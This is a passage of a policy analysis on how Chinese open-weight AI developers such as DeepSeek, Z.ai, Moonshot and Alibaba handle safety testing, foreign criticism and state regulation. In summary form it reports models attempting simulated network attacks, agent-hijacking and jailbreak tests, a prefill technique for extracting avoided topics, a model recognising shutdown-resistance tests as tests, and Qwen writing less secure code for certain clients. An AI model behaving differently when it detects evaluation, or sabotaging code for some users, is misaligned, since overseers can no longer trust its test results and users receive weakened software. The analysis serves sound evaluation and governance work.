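UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. They also tested whether K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so with about 20 of the flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting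 any of these tasks.

Moonshot could have found these results reassuring, because K3 was well behind the best American models and four closed models already on public release had completed the same network attack. It could also have seen a reason for caution, because the developers of those four models kept control of them, whereas Moonshot was about to publish K3's weights. The testers noted that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. They also warned that their simulated network had no active defenders.

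Moonshot evidently went ahead with the release, since a later Chinese assessment groups K3 with open-weight models. The two institutes had not asked Moonshot to wait. Their public assessment described what K3 could do, but made no recommendation about the release and did not criticize it.

### Grades for published safety work

While the tests above measure what models do, two regular ratings mainly measure what companies disclose about their practices. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes one of them twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The scores follow the American grade scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The table compares seven of the companies' scores with their scores in the previous edition,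 the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | No |

The scores of all three Chinese developers fell, and DeepSeek lost more than half of its score. xAI, an American company, lost almost as much. The size of DeepSeek's drop isn't a reliable measure of how much its conduct changed, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator.

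The reviewers had little information to assess. The entries on tests for biological and chemical dangers say only "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3. Z.ai had stated that it released the same version of GLM-5 that it put through its final safety tests, but it gave no details of those tests. The index makes the same recommendations, word for word, to Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which suggests that the reviewers could find few differences to write about. They did credit Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

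Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, the other regular rating, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) rated DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time and reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. The new entrants may have lowered the average, even if no other company disclosed less. Two American companies, xAI and Midjourney, had the lowest scores, at 14 each.

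Developers in China and elsewhere have mostly not responded to these ratings. When the December 2025 edition of the safety index appeared, reporters asked all eight companies for comment. Seven, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did not immediately reply, and xAI sent what seemed to be an automated insult. In 2026, Z.ai answered the institute's 35 questions and scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba, which, like DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer them.

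### Western open-weight developers

Mistral is the most useful comparison because it also publishes weights but is subject to European law and has a largely Western public. It scored lower than every Chinese company in the safety index, including DeepSeek. It had no published safety framework and did not answer the survey, and the reviewers judged that it played down the dangers of advanced AI more than any other company. This suggests that being surrounded by Western critics is not enough to make a developer test carefully.

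Meta did better, but the reviewers graded it on a newer model, Muse Spark, not on its open Llama models. Meta had published test results for Muse Spark and concluded that, without safeguards, the model would pose a high risk of helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Meta still scored below Z.ai and Alibaba in the index's section on current harms, where reviewers criticized its record on child safety.

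A company can publish its weights and also document its work. IBM, which releases open-weight models under the name Granite, scored 95 in the transparency index. It sells mostly to businesses that have to satisfy auditors, which may have given it a stronger reason to disclose than pleasing researchers.

Openness doesn't fully explain weak safeguards either, as Qwen2.5's results in DeepSeek's own tests showed. CAISI's September 2025 comparison could have provided more evidence, because its four American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. But NIST's announcement gives a single jailbreak figure for the American models, so readers cannot compare gpt-oss directly with R1-0528.

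The evidence also depends on which models are evaluated. President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, so a French model with the same faults is less likely to get its own report. The evidence shows that Chinese open-weight models have serious weaknesses, but it gives much less support to the claim that these weaknesses are specific to Chinese models.

Users can remove the safeguards from any downloadable model. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. The user of a downloaded model makes those choices.

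### The argument about a Western lens

According to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, several people in the Chinese AI industry responded to foreign critics in February 2026. They argued that Chinese companies reduce AI risks in their own way and should not be judged by Western standards, and developers stressed cultural context. Defenders can also point out that a company may test its models thoroughly without publishing the results.

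The Future of Life Institute admits that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company that discloses little is also doing little on safety. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary pledges partly because they deal with regulators in other ways.

GLM-5.2's behaviour also supports this defence. Z.ai published no results on agent security, yet none of CAISI's 31 public attacks worked on the model. Such resistance rarely arises by accident, so Z.ai's engineers had probably trained and tested for it without disclosing the work, which a rating based on documents would have missed.

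Unpublished tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to infer from a model's behavior. If a developer measures how much a model helps with work on a pathogen, decides that the risk is acceptable and releases the model unchanged, it will behave as if nobody had checked. A developer with reassuring results would normally want credit for them, which is some reason to doubt that unpublished tests took place. But the developer might have good reasons to keep the results private, for example if the test questions contained dangerous information.

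The appeal to culture is less convincing for the dangers at issue here. Culture may affect which answers about history or religion count as harmful, but an agent that emails its user's password to a stranger does as much harm in Shanghai as in Chicago. Chinese testers look for the same dangers as Western testers do. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety with Chinese developers and foreign researchers, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers around the world. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in late 2025 that a think tank under China's industry ministry had also evaluated the safety of coding models.

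The institute had also tried to correct for a Western lens. It gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each subject, and the panel included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The summary noted that no binding national rule in China explicitly covered the most extreme risks or laid down how to assess them. DeepSeek failed anyway. (The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so Zeng may have been more generous than his colleagues.)

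Private testing also does not help the people who run the model. A hospital that downloads V4 needs to know which attacks work on it, but cannot learn this from tests that DeepSeek keeps private. Researchers, too, cannot think better of a company for work they never hear about.

### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

DeepSeek offers the best chance to see whether criticism changed a developer's conduct, because testers have examined several of its models in turn.

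| Release | What the public learned about safety tests | When |
|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek's own tests of unsafe answers, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper | September 2025 |
| V4 Pro preview, April 2026 | No mention of tests for biological, chemical or cyber dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute | Not applicable |
| V4 Pro 0813, August 2026 | An outside assessment of five kinds of danger, which DeepSeek commissioned | November 2026 |

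The first of these disclosures came out before CAISI's report, so CAISI cannot have prompted it. The V4 preview came seven months after CAISI's criticism and four months after the December safety index, but neither had any visible effect on what DeepSeek published with the preview. The change came later, when Concordia AI published a long assessment of the August version on 26 November 2026. DeepSeek had paid for the assessment, and in December it followed with its first frontier safety policy, which a later section covers.

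The terms between DeepSeek and Concordia AI were fairly strict. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), they agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. It is still a weakness that DeepSeek paid, because a tester who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The Future of Life Institute raises the same objection to outside testing of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models, so DeepSeek's arrangement resembles the usual Western one.

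Concordia AI tested the model in five risk areas: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning behaviour such as resisting shutdown. It compared the August version with the April one and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The August version's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best models in all five areas, though its abilities in hacking and biology caused some concern. Its safeguards had improved substantially since April, but deliberate attacks could still weaken them, and the model behaved much worse without external filters. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had similarly reported that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls than in earlier versions, but also remaining gaps.

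Concordia AI acknowledged that the model often recognised some of the standard tests as tests, including those for resistance to shutdown. The model may have behaved differently because of this, so those results are weaker evidence of how it would act in ordinary use.

The published assessment came too late for the release decision, appearing 15 weeks after the date in the model's name. Some of the comparisons were probably also run after the release, since GLM 5.3 seems to have come out around the beginning of September. On release restraint, DeepSeek acted as it had with R1, publishing the model first and showing its tests afterwards. Its documentation did change, however, because DeepSeek moved from testing its own models to letting someone else publish the result.

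It is much harder to say why the model itself improved between April and August. Struppek and colleagues' test came in May and the failing grade in July, so DeepSeek may have responded to them. But the company had called the April version a preview and presumably meant to improve it anyway. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a copy of the model's description on a hosting company's website, introduces the August version with its much better performance as an agent and its scores against rivals. The better safeguards might have come with the rest of the planned work.

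The decision to hire an outside tester is better evidence of outside influence, because DeepSeek could have finished V4 without one. But that influence may not have been reputational. The assessment's title uses "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act, and its categories closely match those in the Act's accompanying code of practice. In 2026 the European AI Office had also chosen Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations to attend a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. A company preparing for European rules, demands from Beijing or nervous business customers might commission the same assessment as one responding to bad grades.

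### Changes at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai did not steadily publish more test results. Its technical report on GLM-5 gave a score of 43.2% on a benchmark for finding software flaws, but presented it as an achievement rather than as part of a risk assessment. For GLM-5.2, the company published no results on hacking, agent security or safeguards, according to CAISI. Still, the model resisted hijacking better than any other open-weight model CAISI had tested. Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 before CAISI examined it, so that examination cannot explain the improvement. Z.ai could have learned from DeepSeek's bad results the year before, but a company that sells agents to businesses also has a strong commercial reason to stop them from leaking passwords.

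The next release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, looks more like a response to outside testing. On 10 September 2026, less than two months after CAISI's report, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai was releasing the model in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. If Anthropic's tests were fair, its complaint at the end of that month suggests that the staged release did not produce strong safeguards.

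Moonshot's conduct changed as well. In July the British and American testers found that nothing in K3 stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and on 29 October the same newsletter ran a headline that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. Three months is a plausible time for a company to respond to a bad result, but the main story in that issue was China's new export controls on AI, so Moonshot may have had its own government in mind at least as much as the testers.

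## What the Chinese state requires, rewards and forbids

Chinese developers need things from their government that foreign critics don't control, including permission to run a chatbot in China and, since October 2026, registration before they send certain models abroad. A developer that tightens its safeguards after a foreign complaint may be responding to the Chinese government instead. However, most Chinese rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, and a developer can publish weights without offering a service.

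### Rules for services and rules for weights

| Rule | Status | Does it cover publishing weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | No, only services for the public in mainland China |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended | No, it sets out tests for such services |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | No, only services that generate or spread content |
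| Science and technology ethics review, 2023 | Binding | Not specifically, but it covers the research behind a model |
| TC260's safety framework, updated 2025 | Guidance | It warns of misuse but requires nothing |
| Export list, October 2026 | Draft, with registration already binding | Yes, for models above certain thresholds |

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are the main regulation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that a provider whose model could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before launch and register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. To pass the assessment, the provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is adequately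 transparent and reliable.

Article 2 exempts research and applications that do not serve the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) found no provision in the Measures about publishing weights. On that reading, a company could upload a model to Hugging Face without filing anything, and register only when it opened a chatbot to Chinese users. But most large developers want to do both, and training two models is expensive, so the assessment probably also influences the downloadable weights.

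GB/T 45654-2025 turns the Measures into specific tests covering 31 kinds of risk, from forbidden content to unreliable service. The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require services to mark AI-generated material with a visible notice and a tag in the file's metadata, but a company that only publishes weights has no output to label.

Since December 2023, China has required universities, institutes and companies to review research that carries ethical risks. Outside experts must also review some of this work, including the development of models that can sway public opinion. Reviewers could therefore raise concerns about an open-weight model before it is published. But the institution's own committee usually does the first review, and the rules do not specify when to withhold weights.

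TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, comes closest to addressing the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. Its framework covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons as well as loss of human control, and acknowledges that people could misuse open-source models. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies advise providers to monitor a model's inputs and outputs in real time, but an open-weight developer can do this only on its own service.

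Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's binding rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A developer could pass every required assessment without anyone testing whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen.

### The export list of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports. This is the first of these rules to address the release of weights directly. Under the draft's annex, as quoted in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a large model would need an export licence if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

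The compute threshold is high. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one twenty-eighth of the threshold. Many Chinese models save computing power by using only a small part of their parameters for each token, so the top-ten rule may catch more of them than the compute threshold does. None of the three criteria measures danger. A small model trained on virology papers could be more hazardous than a huge one that writes good web pages, and it would need no licence under these thresholds.

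The draft would put little burden on open release. The commerce ministry promised automatic licensing for open-source technology, with approval almost as soon as a company files, in answers to reporters published by 央视新闻 as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Models that are already public fall outside the controls, as does access through an app or a paid online service. But a company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines, and the ministry promised automatic approval only for lower-risk cases, such as installation on the developer's own overseas cloud. The draft would therefore make it easier to release a powerful model openly than to install it for one foreign bank. This is hard to explain as a precaution against misuse, and makes more sense if the ministry mainly wants to keep track of commercial transfers without making Chinese open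 models less popular.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, but the duty to register applied from the day they published the draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week, according to a post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). MiniMax confirmed its own registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence. The ministry leaves exporters to judge whether their technology is on the list. In its answers, it does not mention testing whether the technology is dangerous, and officials would have had little time to do so within a week.

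### Official approval

The state regulates developers, and its approval also gives them status. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. The following month he was among the business leaders who met Xi Jinping. Such invitations take the government almost no effort, but they show banks, local officials and job applicants that the company is in favour.

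Direct state funding seems less important, at least for DeepSeek. The national AI fund put in one billion yuan, about 2% of the company's first outside round. The investors named in a reported $15 billion round in October were Tencent and CATL. DeepSeek could probably have raised the fund's money from other investors, but it could not replace the government's goodwill.

Chinese leaders have repeatedly endorsed open source. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China would "actively promote" open-source AI, according to the news website Seed Daily. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that government support played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open-weight models, but see no guarantee that this support will continue.

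*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) sets out practical motives for the state's support for open weights. Liang told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models on their own computers, and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to those models. It also lets Chinese government offices, banks and the military run a model offline, where no supplier can cut them off. The United States currently has no legal tool for controlling weights that a foreign company has published.

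This gives developers a domestic reward for open release. In the earlier rule for several audiences, official approval would count towards *A*, the approval a developer earns by publishing when it should have tested first. The government may also defend a developer against foreign critics. When American agencies criticised Chinese companies for distillation, the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American firms also used, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*.

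The Chinese state encourages companies to publish their models' weights but does not order them to. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6, then published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 models. These companies made different choices under the same national policy, so the policy cannot be the whole explanation. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, gave commercial reasons for his company's choice. He said Z.ai kept its best model closed in 2024 and changed course after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. He also said American customers would not accept paid online access from a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to release its models openly to enter that market.

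### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi opened that year's World AI Conference with a speech titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026). In the first of his four main points, he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he said AI must be "secure and controllable" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems. Near the end, he also asked for measures to "forestall loss of control".

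In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Stanford, traces the first point's phrase about open source to a national plan from 2017. The plan predates large language models and used the phrase to mean sharing technology in general. Webster disagrees with some foreign observers, who took the point as a promise to keep publishing powerful models whatever the risk. The pairing of openness with control is also old. Chinese law commits the state to weigh development and security equally, and the same Mandarin word usually covers both security and safety. Webster concludes that the government has embraced open models but has not yet decided how to balance them against control.

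The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* says the Chinese term for open source is very loose. In March the state news agency Xinhua used it for chip designs. The government could therefore restrict model weights and still say it supports open source.

The passage on control in Xi's speech is also ambiguous. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She cautions that he may not have meant what Western safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may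 publish.

#### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster argues that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. Since it allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not consider their release an unacceptable risk. That seems right, but officials may not have assessed the models closely. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group says in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged. If officials hadn't looked closely, they might act once someone showed them the danger, whereas officials who had already weighed and accepted it would act only on a larger one.

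He considers several events that could bring tighter limits, but doubts that political dissent will be one of them. A dissident with an open model would still have to reach people through platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts, and the strongest models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars.

A cyberattack is more plausible. Webster asks what would happen if a Chinese open model matched Mythos, the Anthropic system that found long-standing flaws in widely used software. Officials might fear for Chinese networks, or for China's reputation if someone traced a disaster to a Chinese model. But Mythos found those flaws in the hands of skilled staff with enormous computing power. Webster wonders whether many attackers have the skill, the computers and the desire to harm China, and lack only a better model. (His question is about danger to China. Hospitals elsewhere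 have weaker defences and no say in Beijing's decision.)

A laboratory demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen might also alarm leaders. They could ban the release of such models, or require companies to remove dangerous material from training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Chinese rules already cover several stages of development, so officials might judge those measures sufficient without a ban.

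The last consideration favours waiting, because American companies are usually ahead and so should meet new dangers first. Officials in Beijing may believe they will then have several months to block a Chinese release. They would be right only if the Americans notice the danger and make it public, and relying on this becomes riskier as the American lead shrinks.

### Contact with foreign colleagues

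The government can also reduce foreign influence by limiting whom Chinese researchers meet. The evidence that it restricts their travel comes mostly from unnamed sources. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Beijing has published no such rules, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the restrictions affect or whether officials still enforce them. Both reports are plausible, but they don't justify attributing every absence from a foreign conference to a government order.

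There is better evidence that officials worry about technology leaving the country. In July 2026 Reuters, again citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to China's best models (carried by the Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The October export draft, which includes controls on top-ranking models, makes that report more credible. The talks also covered harsher penalties for stealing AI technology, and Cheung and Wang add that officials suggested making leaks an offence under the National Security Law.

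Published criticism would still reach Chinese developers despite these restrictions, because an engineer in Hangzhou can read an English safety report. But an engineer who cannot travel is less likely to hear privately that foreign colleagues think a release was reckless. If leaking became a security offence, the engineer might also hesitate to tell those colleagues about unpublished safety tests, even when the results were good. Foreign researchers could then think worse of the company than it deserved.

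Beijing still allows some of these contacts. It invites foreign scientists to the Shanghai conference. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents. Officials seem comfortable with contact they arrange themselves, but they can make other contact harder, as the withdrawal of travel funding during the NeurIPS dispute showed.

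### Political censorship in Qwen

Censorship is a test case because foreign researchers and the Chinese state want opposite things. Most researchers expect a model to answer factual questions honestly and its developer to document where it does not. Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids generative AI services from producing, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system.

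On 2 October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported new research showing, among other things, that Alibaba's Qwen failed to acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Two companies published measurements later that month.

Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B 145 political questions in Chinese and used another language model to judge the answers. Of the 113 questions it classed as sensitive, it found censorship in 98 answers, or 86.7%. The company then altered the model's weights to remove the censorship, and the number fell to 4, or 3.5%. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The judging is a bigger weakness, because Interpretic did not say which model judged the answers or whether a person checked any of the verdicts, and it published no paper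 or code.

Hirundo tested whether Qwen3-Coder writes less secure code for some clients than for others. It repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, changing only the sentence that named the client. Standard attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

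Hirundo acknowledged that it could not tell whether anyone had caused these gaps on purpose. It tested only one model on one task, which it had picked because it showed the clearest gap among 11. Picking a task this way tends to exaggerate the effect, so the test needs repeating on new tasks before anyone treats the result as a general fact about Qwen.

Both companies had a commercial interest in these findings. Each published a modified Qwen that supposedly fixed the problem, and Hirundo evaluates and repairs models for organisations that run them. The anoni.net community found no independent replication of either study.

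Evidence of political censorship also comes from sources other than these two companies. A February 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, from which Interpretic took its questions, found that Chinese models refused more of them and gave shorter and less accurate answers than foreign models. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. In the same month, China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) used a technique that forces a model to continue from a prewritten sentence. Two US-based researchers had earlier used it to make DeepSeek's R1-0528 list topics it had learned to avoid, and the list was completely different in Chinese.

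As of 1 November, anoni.net could find no response from the Qwen team. In Interpretic's case this means little, since the company had released its model only the day before. But SpeechMap, a public research project, had already found broad censorship in Qwen3's open-weight models in May 2025, and seventeen months later a newer Qwen still avoided most of the sensitive questions in Interpretic's test. The two projects used different questions, so their results don't show whether censorship grew or shrank, but criticism had clearly not ended the censorship.

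It is less clear that Chinese law forced Alibaba to put the censorship into the downloadable weights. The Measures apply to public services in mainland China, and Alibaba could filter its own chatbot separately. SpeechMap noticed many errors from the company's paid service that seemed to come from an additional filter of this kind. But anything Alibaba publishes on ModelScope is available to Chinese users too, and a company that depends on official goodwill has little reason to test the limits of Article 2. Foreign pressure is also weak, because a dissatisfied user can download a modified version instead of boycotting the original.

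Chinese developers would find it hard to act on foreign criticism of censorship, because the state punishes what the critics are asking for. But no Chinese rule forbids testing models for biological weapons risks, and TC260's guidance supports the concern behind such tests. Alibaba's silence on censorship is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to criticism of its testing for dangerous capabilities.

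### Whether the state could enforce restraint

A government that can make companies censor their models could presumably also make them test for dangers. It can demand results before release, whereas foreign researchers usually find problems after the weights are public. Unlike a company's peers, it can also inspect confidential tests and punish a company that has stopped caring about its reputation.

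Chinese officials' reactions could change the decisions in the earlier example, which uses invented numbers. The home recruiter published without testing because its expected loss was 10.6, below the 15 it gained from publishing. Suppose officials had a 90% chance of learning about the breach and would then withdraw one unit of regard, to which the laboratory gave a weight of 5. That would add 4.5 to the expected loss and bring it to 15.1, just enough to make the laboratory test first. If officials instead welcomed fast open releases, and their approval raised *A* from 3 to 8, the gain from publishing would be 20. The home recruiter would then publish untested, and so would the exporter, whose expected loss was exactly 20.

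Chinese scholars have proposed that the state restrict the release of some open models. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would file ordinary open models with regulators, advanced ones would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive would in principle stay closed. Huang Li goes further, calling for a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help people synthesise biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Cheung and Wang, who describe both proposals, note that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience.

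Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make leading developers maintain frontier safety policies. They argue that this would fit China's existing approach to disasters. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and danger tests with agreed thresholds would belong to the first two phases. China already has some testing capacity. An industry ministry think tank evaluated 15 coding models in late 2025 and judged two high-risk, partly because people without expertise could often use them to produce complete attack code.

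Huang's list would give legal force to a norm of restraint in releasing models. The October export draft is much weaker. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that helps find software flaws. If officials applied these entries to general-purpose models with strong hacking abilities, they could block a dangerous release. If they applied them only to specialised tools, a model such as Kimi K3 would at most be subject to the size and ranking thresholds and then receive a licence automatically.

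Restricting exports also differs from withholding a model because it is dangerous. Under some versions of the tiered approach, the most sensitive models would remain available inside China. That might protect a Chinese technological lead and would keep the weights from many criminals abroad, but many people could still obtain and leak them. A policy based on national advantage could also change quickly. If Beijing decided that a powerful open model would embarrass its American rivals, it could approve a release that its own scientists thought unwise.

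State pressure may already explain some of the changes that looked like responses to foreign testers. Z.ai attended the July talks on limiting access to advanced models, two months before its staged release of GLM-5.3. The commerce ministry justified its October controls partly by the danger of AI-generated malware, which gave Moonshot a domestic reason to curb cyber offence. In both cases foreign criticism and official pressure came within the same few months, so the timing does not show which led to the changes.

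## How frontier safety commitments were rewritten in China

A developer in Hangzhou may take the terms of a safety rule from a text written in Seoul, Brussels or Shanghai. Comparing the wording of these texts shows what people kept, cut and added along the way, and can reveal influences that are not visible from the timing of the company's decisions.

In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to decide in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release, and to hold back any model that met that description. Chinese companies left this promise out of the pledge they signed in December 2024. Concordia AI then helped write two frameworks that included it, and DeepSeek adopted a version of it in December 2026.

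### Norm localisation

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya asked why Southeast Asian governments had accepted some foreign ideas and refused others. He compared two cases from the 1990s. In the first, European governments discussed security with their rivals in a standing conference with formal commitments. ASEAN, Southeast Asia's association of states, adopted this practice but dropped much of the formality. The forum it launched in 1994 relied on its members' own habits of informal consultation and consensus. In the second, Thailand proposed in 1998 that members feel free to comment on one another's internal affairs when these caused trouble across borders. This clashed with ASEAN's rule of non-interference, and most other members rejected it.

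Acharya called the process in the first case norm localisation. Local actors rework a foreign norm to suit their own beliefs and institutions, attaching it to something that already exists and dropping the parts that don't fit. He expected this when a new norm would strengthen existing institutions without replacing them, and when its local promoters had enough standing that colleagues didn't see them as agents of outsiders. He expected resistance when a norm threatened strong local beliefs.

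Localisation works because people inside the country find a use for a foreign norm. Unlike a reputational sanction, it could therefore spread the norm to a Chinese developer that didn't care about foreign praise or blame.

Acharya was writing about governments, and his theory is hard to disprove because almost any partial adoption can count as localisation, even one that keeps the vocabulary and discards the substance. It therefore helps to check whether, under each Chinese text, any test result would still stop a release.

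### The pledge of December 2024

Sixteen companies had signed the Seoul Commitments when the British and South Korean governments announced them at their AI summit in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at the summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies about signing beforehand.

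Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer compared it with the Seoul text. Both sets of signatories promised to attack their own models to find severe dangers, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety. Both texts also cover research into risks and the use of AI on global problems, and some of the language is identical. Singer concludes that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. That is probably right, although American companies had made some similar promises at the White House in 2023, and both groups of drafters could have drawn on those.

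The Chinese pledge has more on the security of data and infrastructure than the Seoul text, and it adds a line about safety measures for open-source projects. But it omits the Seoul text's central commitment, which was to set red lines and say what a company would do if a model crossed them. A company could therefore keep every promise in the Chinese pledge and still publish the weights of a model it had found to be extremely dangerous.

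Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted AI to help the economy and was trying to show that it would not overregulate. The signatories may also have had their own reasons. A promise to stop restricts an open-weight developer more than it restricts a company that sells access, because a company that sells access can often stay within its threshold by adding a filter.

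The pledge fits Acharya's account in other ways. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work. Singer sees the pledge as an example of how Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one, because ideas with Chinese roots have more legitimacy at home. In 2023 the government published its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first of the international AI summits.

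Official backing also made the pledge matter within China, not just to foreigners. The same alliance had produced an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer says its recommendations became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might sign partly to be on good terms with the people who would write the next regulation.

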